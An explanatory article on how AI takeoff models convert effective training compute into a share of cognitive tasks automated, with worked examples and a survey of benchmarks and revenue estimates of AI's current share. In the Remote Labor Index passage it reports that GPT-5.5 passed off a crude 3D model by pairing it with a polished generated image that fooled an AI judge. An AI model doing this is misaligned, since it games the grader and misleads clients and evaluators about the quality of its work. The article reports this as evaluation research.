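# How AI takeoff models turn compute into a share of cognitive tasks automated

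## What does it mean to turn compute into a share of work automated?

Models of AI takeoff estimate how quickly AI could go from doing a modest part of human mental work to doing all of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* uses "takeoff" for the time from human-level AI to AI far beyond any human. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses it for an earlier period. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100% of them. "Readily" means that organisations could, within a year, profitably make the changes needed to use the AI. Davidson thinks more of the disagreement about takeoff speed is about this earlier period.

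Forecasters can measure how much computing power developers use and project how fast it will grow, but they can't observe in advance what future AI will be able to do. A takeoff model therefore needs a rule that converts the amount of compute behind the best AI system into the percentage of human cognitive work that the system could do. This percentage is called the automation share, and the rule is called the automation curve.

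### Counting compute

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP (a one followed by 23 zeros), according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post that revisits a 2020 AI forecast.

Forecasters compare numbers this large in factors of ten, called orders of magnitude (OOMs). Two OOMs is a factor of 100, and four is a factor of 10,000. The number of OOMs between two quantities is the base-ten logarithm of their ratio, so it doesn't have to be a whole number. Davidson estimates that GPT-3's training run was roughly 300 times the size of GPT-2's, a difference of about 2.5 OOMs.

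Developers use compute in two ways. Training compute is the FLOP used to create a model, a process that Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* likens to trial and error on a massive scale. Inference compute is the FLOP used to run the finished model. Training takes far more compute than running a single copy, as an example from the blog Astral Codex Ten shows. Suppose a developer trains a human-level system with 10^32 FLOP over four months, then uses a tenth of the same chips to run it, and each copy needs 10^16 FLOP per second. Four months is about 10^7 seconds, so the chips perform 10^25 FLOP per second. A tenth of that is 10^24, enough for 100 million copies.

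A developer with enough compute to train a capable system can usually run many copies of it, so most takeoff models treat training as the main constraint on automation. Training and running compute are not fully separate, though, because letting a model work longer on each problem can make up for some missing training.

A raw count of FLOP misses one thing, which is that algorithms improve. A developer with better methods gets a better model out of the same chips. Forecasters fold this into a single quantity, effective compute, which Davidson defines for the largest training run as a product:

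effective compute = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Software quality here means how much training a developer gets out of each physical FLOP, relative to a base year, usually 2020. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, one FLOP provides as much training as ten did in the base year.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated that AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP and $1 million to train, or 10^17 FLOP per dollar. With AlphaStar's software quality set to 1, its effective compute is also about 10^23 FLOP. If a later developer spends $100 million, buys chips that deliver twice as many FLOP per dollar, and uses algorithms five times as efficient, its physical compute is 10^8 × 2 × 10^17, or 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 200 times AlphaStar's. Its effective compute is five times larger than that, or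 10^26 FLOP. This is 1,000 times AlphaStar's, a gain of 3 OOMs. In logarithms the three gains add up, with 2 OOMs from spending, 0.3 from chips and 0.7 from software.

This accounting depends on Davidson's strong assumption that some amount of compute, however large, would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, and that later ideas only reduce that amount. In these models, AGI means AI that can do about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. If some human skill depends on an idea nobody has had yet, and no amount of compute can substitute for that idea, then no amount of effective FLOP corresponds to that skill and the curve never reaches 100%.

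### Tasks, thresholds and a rising tide

The models take a fixed set of tasks and give each one a weight (Davidson uses its economic value in 2020) and a threshold, which is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do it. The automation share at any level of compute is the sum of the weights of the tasks whose thresholds are at or below that level.

Here is a toy economy with five kinds of cognitive work. All of its numbers are invented.

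| Kind of work | Share of total value | Effective compute needed (FLOP) | Automation share once reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry | 5% | 10^25 | 5% |
| Customer service calls | 15% | 10^27 | 20% |
| Routine programming | 30% | 10^29 | 50% |
| Financial analysis | 30% | 10^31 | 80% |
| Running a long research project | 20% | 10^33 | 100% |

A developer who trains with 10^28 FLOP gets AI that can do a fifth of the work by value, the same as with 10^27, because no threshold lies in between. With thousands of tasks instead of five, the steps become a smooth curve. The most important number for takeoff is the distance between the 20% row and the 100% row, which Davidson calls the effective FLOP gap. In the toy economy, this gap is 6 OOMs, from 10^27 to 10^33 FLOP.

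The image behind this arithmetic is older than the models. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) described a "landscape of human competence", with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the mountain peaks. Advancing computer performance is water that slowly floods the land. Moravec wrote that the water had begun to drown the lowlands half a century earlier and had since reached the foothills, and that at the current rate it would cover the peaks within another fifty years.

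Davidson borrowed Moravec's image of rising water to explain the effective FLOP gap. AI can readily perform the tasks that are under water, and AGI arrives when the last summit is submerged. In Davidson's version, the water level is the effective compute of the largest training run. Moravec instead measured the speed of the machine doing the work, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and estimated that 100 million MIPS would match a human brain. He did foresee the split between training and use. He expected big computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, to do the learning, and manufacturers to then copy the results into every robot.

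The water metaphor simplifies in two ways. Water has the same level everywhere, so a single number must determine what AI can and cannot do. The ground also stays fixed, although real economies create new work as old work disappears. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth from the institute Epoch AI that uses the same idea, acknowledges that its measure reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and that its set of tasks is simple and static.

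### From one threshold to a range

The modern version of the idea began with a single threshold, the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated this threshold in 2020 for the algorithms of that year, as part of a forecast of transformative AI. She used biological reference points, or anchors: the computation a human brain performs, the computation in a human lifetime of learning, and, at the high end, the computation in all the animal brains of evolutionary history. Her main approach, which scales up existing neural networks to roughly the brain's level of computation, gave medians from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on how long a stretch of experience each training example has to cover. She gave a 10% chance that the requirement exceeds even the evolutionary anchor.

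Cotra's estimates of the compute threshold ranged over many orders of magnitude, but each assumed a single threshold. To get a date, she assumed that better algorithms lower the requirement each year while cheaper chips and bigger budgets raise the compute available. Transformative AI becomes affordable when the available compute meets the requirement. Her median date was around 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* has since called her premises impressively sound and her date about twenty years too late.

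A model with a single threshold leaves out the effects of AI systems that fall short of it. Cotra thought it likely that networks trained on short tasks, with methods much like those of 2020, could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of economically valuable labour, including some customer service, personal assistance and routine research support. But her forecasting method did not account for such systems, and it treated AI as contributing nothing to its own progress until it crossed the threshold.

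Davidson built on Cotra's model but let the pace of hardware and software progress depend on how much money and labour goes into research, where she had assumed steady trends. He also replaced her single threshold with a range. The top is the same kind of estimate as hers, the compute needed for AI that can perform 100% of cognitive tasks. The bottom is the compute needed for AI that can perform 20%, a figure he calls fairly arbitrary. His best guess is that the two are 4 OOMs apart. He interpolates the thresholds for the percentages in between, as he explains in a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*.

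When automation is spread over a range of compute, AI that can do 30% or 60% of tasks takes over part of the research on chips and algorithms and adds to the economic output that pays for larger training runs, so progress speeds up along the way. Suppose AGI needs 10^36 effective FLOP, and compare a world where the 20% threshold is 10^34 with one where it is 10^30. Takeoff lasts longer in the second world because effective compute has to grow more between the 20% threshold and AGI. But AGI also arrives earlier there, because useful AI appears sooner and has more time to speed up progress.

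### Distance divided by speed

The length of takeoff then follows from a relation that any traveller knows:

takeoff time in years ≈ effective FLOP gap in OOMs ÷ growth of effective compute in OOMs per year

The growth rate of effective compute, in OOMs a year, is the sum of the growth rates of its three factors. A doubling is about 0.3 OOMs. If software quality doubles every two years, FLOP per dollar every three years and spending every fifteen months, effective compute grows by about 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.24, or roughly 0.5 OOMs a year, which is a little more than tripling.

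At this speed, a gap of 2 OOMs takes four years to cross and a gap of 6 OOMs takes twelve. Crossing the narrow gap takes 100 times more compute and crossing the wide one takes a million times more, but the wide gap takes only three times as long because every factor of ten takes the same time under steady exponential growth. Twelve years is still much more warning than four, and the difference comes entirely from where the thresholds are. In the toy economy above, lowering the top threshold from 10^33 to 10^29, along with the thresholds for the two middle kinds of work, would turn the long takeoff into the short one.

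Davidson treats the relation as an approximation. It ignores whether there are enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who now does the work, though he found that a chip shortage seldom holds automation back. Effective compute also doesn't grow at a constant speed. In his estimate for a world where AI does not yet help with research, it first grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year, while developers can still claim a larger share of the world's AI chips for a single training run, and then slows to about 0.4. He assumes that claiming a larger share gives a one-time gain of about 1 OOM. A 2-OOM gap then takes only two to three years to cross and a 6-OOM gap takes over twelve, so narrow gaps are even quicker to cross than the constant-speed example suggests. Help from AI speeds up growth again. If capabilities come in jumps, a wide gap offers little protection, since a single advance could carry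 AI across most of it.

### The main families of models

Four groups of models use some form of this mapping:

- Davidson's Full Takeoff Model recalculates the largest training run at each time step, reads off the share of tasks AI can do, and feeds the extra output back into research and investment.
- Epoch AI's *GATE* joins a mapping from training and inference compute to the share of tasks automated with a standard model of economic growth, in which an idealised planner decides how much to invest in AI.
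- Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, spread tasks out by the compute a machine needs to carry them out, and compare a world where that requirement has a ceiling with one where it has none.
- The AI Futures Model, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, concentrates on AI research itself, following the automation of programming and then of the judgement that decides which experiments to run.

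## What counts as a cognitive task, and how are tasks weighted?

All of these models put a share of human work on the vertical axis of the automation curve, so their builders have to decide what counts as work and how much each piece of it counts. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* defines a cognitive task as any part of a workflow that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. This includes almost all office work and large parts of manual jobs. A plumber does cognitive tasks when taking in the sights and sounds of the problem, choosing a plan and deciding from second to second what to do next, but not when turning the wrench. An AI that could do 100% of cognitive tasks could therefore talk someone through any repair, but it would need a person or a robot to carry it out.

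Tasks such as proofreading a document or giving medical advice contain subtasks, which may contain subtasks of their own. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson counts only the smallest ones as tasks, so that he never has to give an AI partial credit. He doesn't list them, and he concedes that no one can yet straightforwardly measure the share of them that AI can do.

### Two tests of what AI can do

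Davidson's basic test is whether AI can readily perform a task, meaning that adapting the work to AI would be profitable and take no more than a year. However well an AI could assess insurance claims, it would fail this test if the insurer first had to spend three years converting its records. If the conversion took two months and paid for itself, the AI could readily perform the task.

The stricter test is whether AI could readily automate the task, which also requires enough compute to run AI in place of everyone who does it. An AI that can readily perform half of all cognitive tasks can't automate half of them if there are only enough chips to run one copy. In the *Takeoff speeds report*'s example, if people write a billion emails a day, AI has to write more than a billion equally useful ones to replace them. The compute needed to automate one task can also rise as AI automates others.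 Once AI takes over email, people may spend the time on programming instead, and replacing everyone who programs then takes more copies of the AI.

Davidson measures the effective FLOP gap with the basic test because the gap concerns training. He measures takeoff time with the stricter test, so takeoff time also depends on how many AI copies developers can run.

### Choosing the weights

Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020, and the *Takeoff speeds report* measures this value by pay:

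weight of a task = total pay people earn while doing it ÷ total pay for all tasks

A worker's pay for a task is their hourly wage multiplied by the hours they spend on it. A lawyer who earns $100 an hour and spends 300 hours a year drafting contracts adds $30,000 to the total pay for that task. Unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, has no weight.

Tasks can also be weighted in other ways, and the choice can change the automated share a lot. In the invented economy below, an AI can readily perform two of the five cognitive tasks. A task's value added is its pay plus the profits and returns on equipment that come from it.

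| Task | Can the AI do it? | Hours worked (millions) | Hourly wage | Total pay ($ millions) | Value added ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customer queries | Yes | 40 | $15 | 600 | 700 |
| Bookkeeping | Yes | 20 | $20 | 400 | 500 |
| Diagnosing plumbing faults | No | 20 | $30 | 600 | 800 |
| Writing software | No | 15 | $80 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| Negotiating large contracts | No | 5 | $240 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
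| Total | 2 of 5 | 100 | | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| **The AI's share** | **40%** | **60%** | | **25%** | **15%** |

If tasks are weighted by pay, this AI has already passed the 20% mark at which Davidson starts measuring takeoff, but if they are weighted by value added, it has not. An AI that could do bookkeeping and software instead would also score 40% by number of tasks, but 35% by hours, 40% by pay and 44% by value added. Which weighting gives the highest share depends on whether AI masters badly paid or well-paid work first.

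Weighting tasks by hours shows how much working time AI could free up. Weighting by value added is closest to GDP, but it requires dividing a firm's profits among its tasks, which is hard when the firm can't do without any of them. Counting tasks is simplest, but the count depends on how finely the list divides the work. If the list splits writing software into design, coding, testing, debugging and documentation, the first AI's share drops from two in five (40%) to two in nine (22%), although neither the AI nor the economy has changed. Weighting by hours or pay avoids this problem, because the five parts together take the same hours and earn the same pay as the original task.

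Weighting tasks by pay also suits takeoff models because, as Davidson notes, a share of tasks weighted by economic value fits easily into economists' existing models of automation. But wages reflect scarcity and location as well as importance, so an hour of customer service counts for more in a rich country than in a poor one.

### Why the clock starts at 20%

Davidson thinks 5% would be too low a starting point, because a few one-off successes such as automated driving could account for it. Starting at 50% would be too late, because AI might already be transforming the economy by then. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to workers, so his starting point of 20% represents work worth about $10 trillion a year. He thinks this figure is a little high because many tasks are partly physical, although AI would probably also produce more than the people it replaced.

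The starting threshold affects the reported length of takeoff. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, takeoff in the previous section's toy economy lasts sixteen years measured from 5% automation, twelve from 20% and eight from 50%. Two forecasters who agree about the technology could therefore report takeoff times that differ by a factor of two.

Davidson also considered timing takeoff by economic growth, from the year GDP grows by 5% to the year it grows by 20%. Growth is much easier to measure, but it can lag behind what AI can do, and shortages of physical equipment can hold it back. He trusts his capability forecasts more, but the *Takeoff speeds report* concedes that the capability measures may be "made-up concepts derived from a growth model but not grounded in reality".

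### New tasks and falling prices

Davidson fixes both the list of tasks and their weights at 2020, although he acknowledges that people introduce new tasks over time and that AI will add more. There could be many of these new tasks. The economist David Autor and his co-authors found that most current employment is in job specialties that appeared only in the twentieth century or later, according to *The Jobless AI Future Is Still a Long Way Off*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. If AI creates new work on a similar scale, a system that could do every task of 2020 might still leave plenty of work for people.

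In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh divide work into "atomistic" tasks, small mental operations that don't change over time, and argue that innovation only recombines them. Their example is prompt engineering, the work of writing instructions for AI systems. The job is new, but it consists of deciding what output one wants, drafting a request, reading and judging the result, and deciding whether to try again, all of which people did long before generative AI. On this view, an AI that could do every atomistic task could also do any new job.

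Using 2020 task weights works better for defining 100% automation than for lower percentages. New jobs change how much time and pay go to each atomistic task, so an AI that can do 20% of the work under 2020 weights might be able to do 10% or 40% of what people are paid for ten years later. A modeller could instead define AGI as AI that can do all the tasks that exist when it arrives, and raise the compute estimate to match. But which tasks exist by then depends on how quickly AI develops, which is what the model is supposed to predict.

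Existing tasks also change in value. When technology makes one kind of work much cheaper, a larger share of spending often goes to the work that hasn't become cheaper. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Suppose AI takes over customer queries and bookkeeping in the invented economy at a tenth of the cost, and firms buy the same amount of both. Spending on the two falls from $1,000 million to $100 million, while the other three tasks still cost $3,000 million. The automated tasks' share of spending falls from 25% to about 3%.

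If forecasters updated the weights every year, the automation share could therefore fall even as AI took over more work. Fixed 2020 weights prevent this, but a figure of 25% then describes tasks that account for little of the economy's current spending. Davidson accepts that Baumol effects will shrink the fraction of GDP that goes to tasks once AI does them, but points out that his $10 trillion figure is the effect on total GDP, which this shrinkage doesn't change.

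### Reliability, cost and the size of a task

The models treat every task as something AI either can or can't do, but real systems often do a task well on some attempts and badly on others. Small error rates add up over a long piece of work. If a job has 20 steps and an AI gets each one right 95% of the time, with independent errors, it gets all 20 right only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is 82%. The profit condition in the readily-perform test deals with part of this problem, because an AI isn't worth adopting if its mistakes cost more to find and fix than it saves. The condition also means that some tasks require more reliability than others. An AI that sets drug doses has to be right far more often than one that suggests headlines.

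The automation share also doesn't specify how much the AI costs to run. The *Takeoff speeds report* defends this omission with a rough calculation. A chip that rented for about $1 an hour performed about 10^14 FLOP per second, and a standard median estimate of the brain's computation is 10^15 FLOP per second, so matching the brain's computation cost about $10 an hour. Since compute keeps getting cheaper, Davidson expects AI to undercut people once it can do their tasks. He adds that heavy demand for chips could push their price back up, and that AI may at first be very expensive to run on valuable tasks. If it is, he thinks the date when automation becomes profitable is more meaningful than the date when AI can first do the work.

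In the invented economy, those dates could be far apart. Suppose an AI can do all five tasks but costs $100 for each hour of human work it replaces. Only contract negotiation, at $240 an hour, is worth automating. The AI's share of tasks is 100% if measured by ability, but the work it can profitably automate accounts for 30% of pay and 5% of working hours.

Measuring the share also requires a list of tasks, and the official lists are coarse. O*NET, a US government database of occupations, describes what people in each one do. One of its top five entries for economists is teaching the theories, principles and methods of economics. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh point out that this entry includes planning, recalling theories, preparing slides, speaking, answering questions, grading problem sets and reading students' faces. Suppose an entry has ten equally paid parts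 and AI can do eight of them. The entry is 80% automatable, but a researcher who must label the whole entry as automatable or not will record either 100% or 0%. Estimates of what current AI can do also have this problem.

### Why 20% of tasks is not 20% of jobs

Davidson's measure counts tasks, though Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* mistakenly describes the starting point of takeoff as AI that can do "20% of all human jobs". Most jobs combine many tasks, and a 2018 study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, which Davidson cites, found that most occupations include some tasks that machine learning could automate, but few are fully automatable.

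If each of 100 workers spends a fifth of their time on tasks AI can do, AI can't do anyone's whole job, but the employer could produce the same output with 80 people. If lower costs raise demand by 25%, the employer needs all 100 again. In Davidson's model, people whose tasks AI takes over move immediately to the tasks that remain, so 20% automation doesn't imply 20% unemployment. He lists this instant reallocation as a limitation, since real workers take time to move.

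The tasks that AI doesn't automate may also become more valuable. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an article from the Economic Innovation Group think tank, draws on the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, in which production depends on several essential activities and doing one badly reduces the value of the whole. A worker who hands routine tasks to AI has more time to do the others well. According to the article, wages and employment can also move in opposite directions. If a task comes to need less expertise, more people can do it, so employment may rise while pay falls. A forecaster can't predict these changes from the automation share alone.

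Weighting tasks by pay further widens the gap between tasks and jobs. In the invented economy, tasks that account for 25% of pay take up 60% of working hours, and an AI that could only negotiate contracts would cover 30% of pay but 5% of hours.

Employers may also not use an AI that passes both of Davidson's tests. AEI's *The End of Work*, another commentary, argues that an AI's ability to draft a tight legal brief does not mean a law firm has reorganised to do without most of its lawyers, whose work also includes judgement, client trust and taking responsibility for decisions. The *Takeoff speeds report* separates the takeoff of AI's capabilities from the takeoff of its impact, and allows that either could be faster. Regulation could spread the impact over decades after a quick rise in capabilities. It could also hold the impact near zero until AI was advanced enough to override the restrictions,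 in which case the automation share would have risen from 20% to 100% with almost no effect on employment along the way.

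## What share of economic tasks can AI do today?

Researchers have no complete list of cognitive tasks to test, so they have estimated the share AI can do today from job descriptions, graded samples of work, whole freelance projects, records of AI use, and customer spending on AI. The estimates range from about 0.3% to 74% because the methods cover different tasks and use different standards for deciding whether AI can do a task.

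### Ratings of what AI could speed up

For the earliest estimates, researchers read the job descriptions in O*NET and judged whether a language model could help with each task. A job's exposure is the share of its tasks that a model could help with. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023) counted a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time a person needs for it without lowering the quality. It estimated that a language model alone would do this for about 15% of US workers' tasks, and that software built around such models would raise the figure to between 47% and 56%.

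By the 56% figure, AI passed 20% of tasks in the same year that Davidson put the share below 1%. But when AI halves the time a task takes, a person still does the other half. If all tasks took equally long and AI exactly halved the time for exposed ones, 15% exposure would free 7.5% of working hours and 56% would free 28%. The 56% figure also depended on software that developers had not yet built.

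These ratings were predictions about tasks that nobody had yet given to an AI. Researchers now rely more on evidence from work that AI has done. For example, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) uses over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 text tasks derived from O*NET. It covers only tasks that language models could plausibly address, so a success rate on them is not the share of all economic tasks that AI can do.

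### Work samples that experts grade

In OpenAI's test GDPval, experts compare an AI's finished work with a professional's and pick the better one or call a tie. The test has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, and they are built from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). A professional needs about seven hours for one task, according to *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review from Epoch AI. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a price quote as a spreadsheet, using a price list and standards from the World Health Organization.

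By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had the highest score, 74%. It won 60% of the comparisons and tied 14%. Brand and Burnham prefer to count ties as successes because some tasks leave little room to improve on the professional's work. Developers have released much stronger models since February, so 74% is probably too low for late 2026.

A score of 74% on GDPval applies only to the tasks in the benchmark, not to all cognitive work. OpenAI picked occupations with a lot of digital work, and each occupation contributes 30 tasks regardless of how many people work in it or what they earn. If tasks like these made up 27% of all cognitive work by pay, a 74% success rate on them would amount to 20% of the total. GDPval doesn't measure what share of cognitive work such tasks actually make up.

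The score is also an average. In takeoff models, AI either can or can't do a task, so 74% would mean that it always succeeds on about three tasks in four. The same score could come from an AI that succeeds on every task three times in four. Such an AI might still pass the profit condition in Davidson's readily-perform test. Suppose checking a seven-hour task takes one hour, and a professional redoes the work whenever the AI fails. The average time per task is then 1 + 0.26 × 7, or 2.8 hours instead of seven. In general, handing over a task saves time when

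success rate > checking time ÷ time to do the task by hand

Here the success rate only has to exceed one in seven, or 14%, assuming the checker catches every mistake and the AI costs almost nothing.

GDPval is easier than office work in another way, because the AI gets all the necessary information at the start and never has to ask a client what they meant. APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor, gives some idea of how much this matters. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and take experts only about two hours each. But the AI has to find what it needs among files from unrelated clients and half-finished projects. The highest score on APEX-Agents was 30% when the highest on GDPval was 74%. Untidy files may not explain the whole difference, since the task writers also used language models to make the tasks harder.

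Brand and Burnham point out that about 5% of GDPval tasks assume a date that has now passed, which has made them easier. For example, an AI asked to analyse the energy market of early 2025 as if it were still in the future can now look up what happened.

### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests whether AI can deliver a complete project. It uses 240 jobs that clients had already paid freelancers to do on the platform Upwork, including product animations, floor plans, music arrangements and data analysis. The freelancers reported spending 29 hours per project on average. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

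In October 2025, the best AI managed this on 2.5% of the 240 projects. By July 2026 the record was 15.8%, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen reported in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 led the 10 November 2026 ranking with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%.

Better models account for only part of the rise, because the evaluators also gave AI better working conditions. At first, models had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the money ran out. These changes make the trend harder to interpret, but they bring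 the recent scores closer to Davidson's test, which allows organisations up to a year to adapt their work to AI.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it adjusted to match the 3.3% pass rate that people gave older models. On newer models, the judge passed far too many projects: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.25% for people, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows why. It required a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model and used an image generator to produce a good-looking picture. A judge can discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right software. The 41.3% is credible in large part because people graded the projects.

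The index counts all projects equally, whereas Davidson weights tasks by pay. Clients paid about $600 per project on average, but Scale AI gives a median of only $200, so a minority of expensive projects account for most of the pay. If the 99 projects that Fable 5.2 completed were the cheapest, they would make up at most 14% of the $140,000 that clients paid. They are unlikely to have been the cheapest, because the Center for AI Safety found in July that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, and longer projects generally paid more. The share by pay is probably nearer to the index's 41% than to 14%.

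Whether AI is worth using also depends on what it costs to run. In July, the evaluators let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on a project and other models up to $50. If a client spends $150 on an attempt with a 41.3% chance of success, the attempt pays for itself only when the project would otherwise cost more than about $363 (150 ÷ 0.413), not counting the cost of checking the result. At that price, AI would be worth trying on a project of average cost but not on one of median cost. Most attempts cost less than the limit, though, and the price of a given level of ability tends to fall over time.

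Someone can do each of the 240 projects entirely at a computer from a written brief, and an evaluator can judge the result by looking or listening. The projects leave out conversations with the client, jobs that last for months, and most of what happens inside a company. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on work that Epoch AI itself needed, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

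### What people already use AI for

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Anthropic's Claude models. The newest edition, from June 2026, draws on a continuous sample of conversations. Software matches each work conversation to an O*NET task. Anthropic uses the term "observed exposure" for the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude. Anthropic (2026) also surveyed users about what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, and linked about 9,700 users' answers to their usage records.

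Across occupations, the share that workers reported was higher than observed exposure but lower than theoretical exposure, which is what a language model could in principle do. Over a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within 12 months. People with at least 15 years' experience put the current share about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. Many of the experienced workers said AI lacks the judgement and knowledge of context their work needs.

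These answers can't be used to estimate the share of tasks automated across the economy. People in computing and mathematical jobs made up roughly 30% of respondents but only 4% of US workers, and Anthropic left out people who seldom use Claude. Those who delegate most also reported the highest shares, either because they have seen what AI can finish alone or because people with more faith in AI delegate more.

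Usage records can both understate and overstate the share of tasks AI can do. They miss tasks that AI could do but nobody has given to Claude, including everything people do with other companies' models. They also include tasks that Claude only helped with. A typical blog post written in Claude's chat product or its office assistant, Cowork, took 13 rounds of back-and-forth with the user, while one written in Claude Code, which works more independently, took a single instruction. Both count as use, but the 13 rounds suggest that a person was still doing much of the work.

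### What customers pay

Davidson based his 2023 estimate on a comparison between the AI market and workers' total income. He put workers' income at about $50 trillion a year, so 1% of their work was worth about $0.5 trillion. Estimates of the AI market then ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, or 0.02% to 0.2% of workers' income. Davidson concluded that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, though he acknowledged that its effect on GDP might be larger than its market.

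AI companies' sales have grown quickly since then. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes revenue growth at the leading companies in 2025 as historically fast. As a rough assumption, suppose that customers now pay $150 billion a year for AI. Dividing by the $500 billion that corresponds to each 1% gives

150 ÷ 500 = 0.3% of cognitive tasks

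If actual revenue were twice the assumed figure, the estimated share would still be only 0.6%. A 20% share corresponds to $10 trillion, about 67 times the assumed revenue.

This sum treats a dollar of AI revenue as if it replaced a dollar of wages. If AI does a task for a tenth of the wage, each dollar of revenue stands for ten dollars of work. The corrected estimate is

share of tasks ≈ AI revenue ÷ (AI's price as a fraction of the wage × $50 trillion)

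With revenue of $150 billion, AI's share of tasks is 0.3% if it costs as much as a person, 3% if it costs a tenth as much, and 30% if it costs a hundredth as much. We therefore can't rule out from revenue alone that AI has passed the 20% mark. The spending limits in the Remote Labor Index give a rough idea of how AI's cost compares with a person's. They are $50 to $150, for projects that cost $600 on average and $200 at the median, or between 8% and 75% of the human price. That would put AI's share between 0.4% and 3.6%. AI probably costs a much smaller fraction of the wage on simpler tasks, which would push the share up.

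Other errors go in both directions. Some revenue comes from AI use that replaces no paid work. About 35% of weekday conversations in Claude's chat and office products are personal, as are nearly half of weekend conversations. But customers often get far more value than they pay for. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026, American consumers were gaining $172 billion a year from generative AI beyond what they paid. Much of that gain presumably comes from unpaid activities, which have no weight in Davidson's measure.

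The larger weakness is that revenue measures only what customers have bought so far. If a bank could profitably hand its paperwork to AI next year, that work counts toward the share of tasks AI can readily perform, but it adds nothing to revenue yet. The revenue method does cover the whole economy without requiring a sample. AI revenue would have to be dozens of times larger than $150 billion for AI to have taken over a fifth of cognitive work at anything close to human prices.

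### Has AI passed the 20% mark?

| Method | What counts as doing a task | Latest result | Past 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure ratings | AI could halve the time a person needs | 15% of US tasks with a language model alone, 47–56% with added software (2023) | Yes with added software, but a person still does part of each task |
| GDPval | Experts judge AI's work as good as a professional's | 74% of sampled tasks (February 2026) | Yes in the sample; overall only if such tasks are at least 27% of cognitive work by pay |
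| Remote Labor Index | A client would accept the whole project | 41.3% of sampled projects (November 2026) | Yes in the sample; overall only if AI does as well on about half of cognitive work by pay |
| Anthropic Economic Index | People already do the task with Claude | Below what users say AI could do, which is below theoretical exposure (June 2026) | Can't tell |
| Revenue | Customers pay for AI to do it | About 0.3% on an assumed $150 billion of revenue, or 0.4–3.6% after a rough price correction | No, unless AI costs less than about 1.5% of the wage |

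A single task can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, the price quote for medical equipment might take an account manager seven hours at $40 an hour, or $280 in wages. If AI can halve that time, the task counts as exposed. If the AI has the price list and its quote is as good as the manager's, the task also counts as a success on GDPval. Handling the whole order is harder, because the client may change their mind and someone has to find out what they need. If the manager's employer hasn't bought any AI, the task won't appear in any usage records. If the employer does buy AI and it produces the quote for $2.80, the revenue method counts only 1% of the work's value.

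The Remote Labor Index comes closest to testing whether AI can "readily perform" a task. It uses real projects, its evaluators judge the work as a client would, and the prices of both the human work and the AI's attempt are available, so readers can check whether using AI would save money. It is stricter than Davidson's test in one respect, because an AI that does nine of a job's ten steps gets no credit, while Davidson counts the smallest steps separately. GDPval covers a much wider range of occupations, but its score doesn't account for costs.

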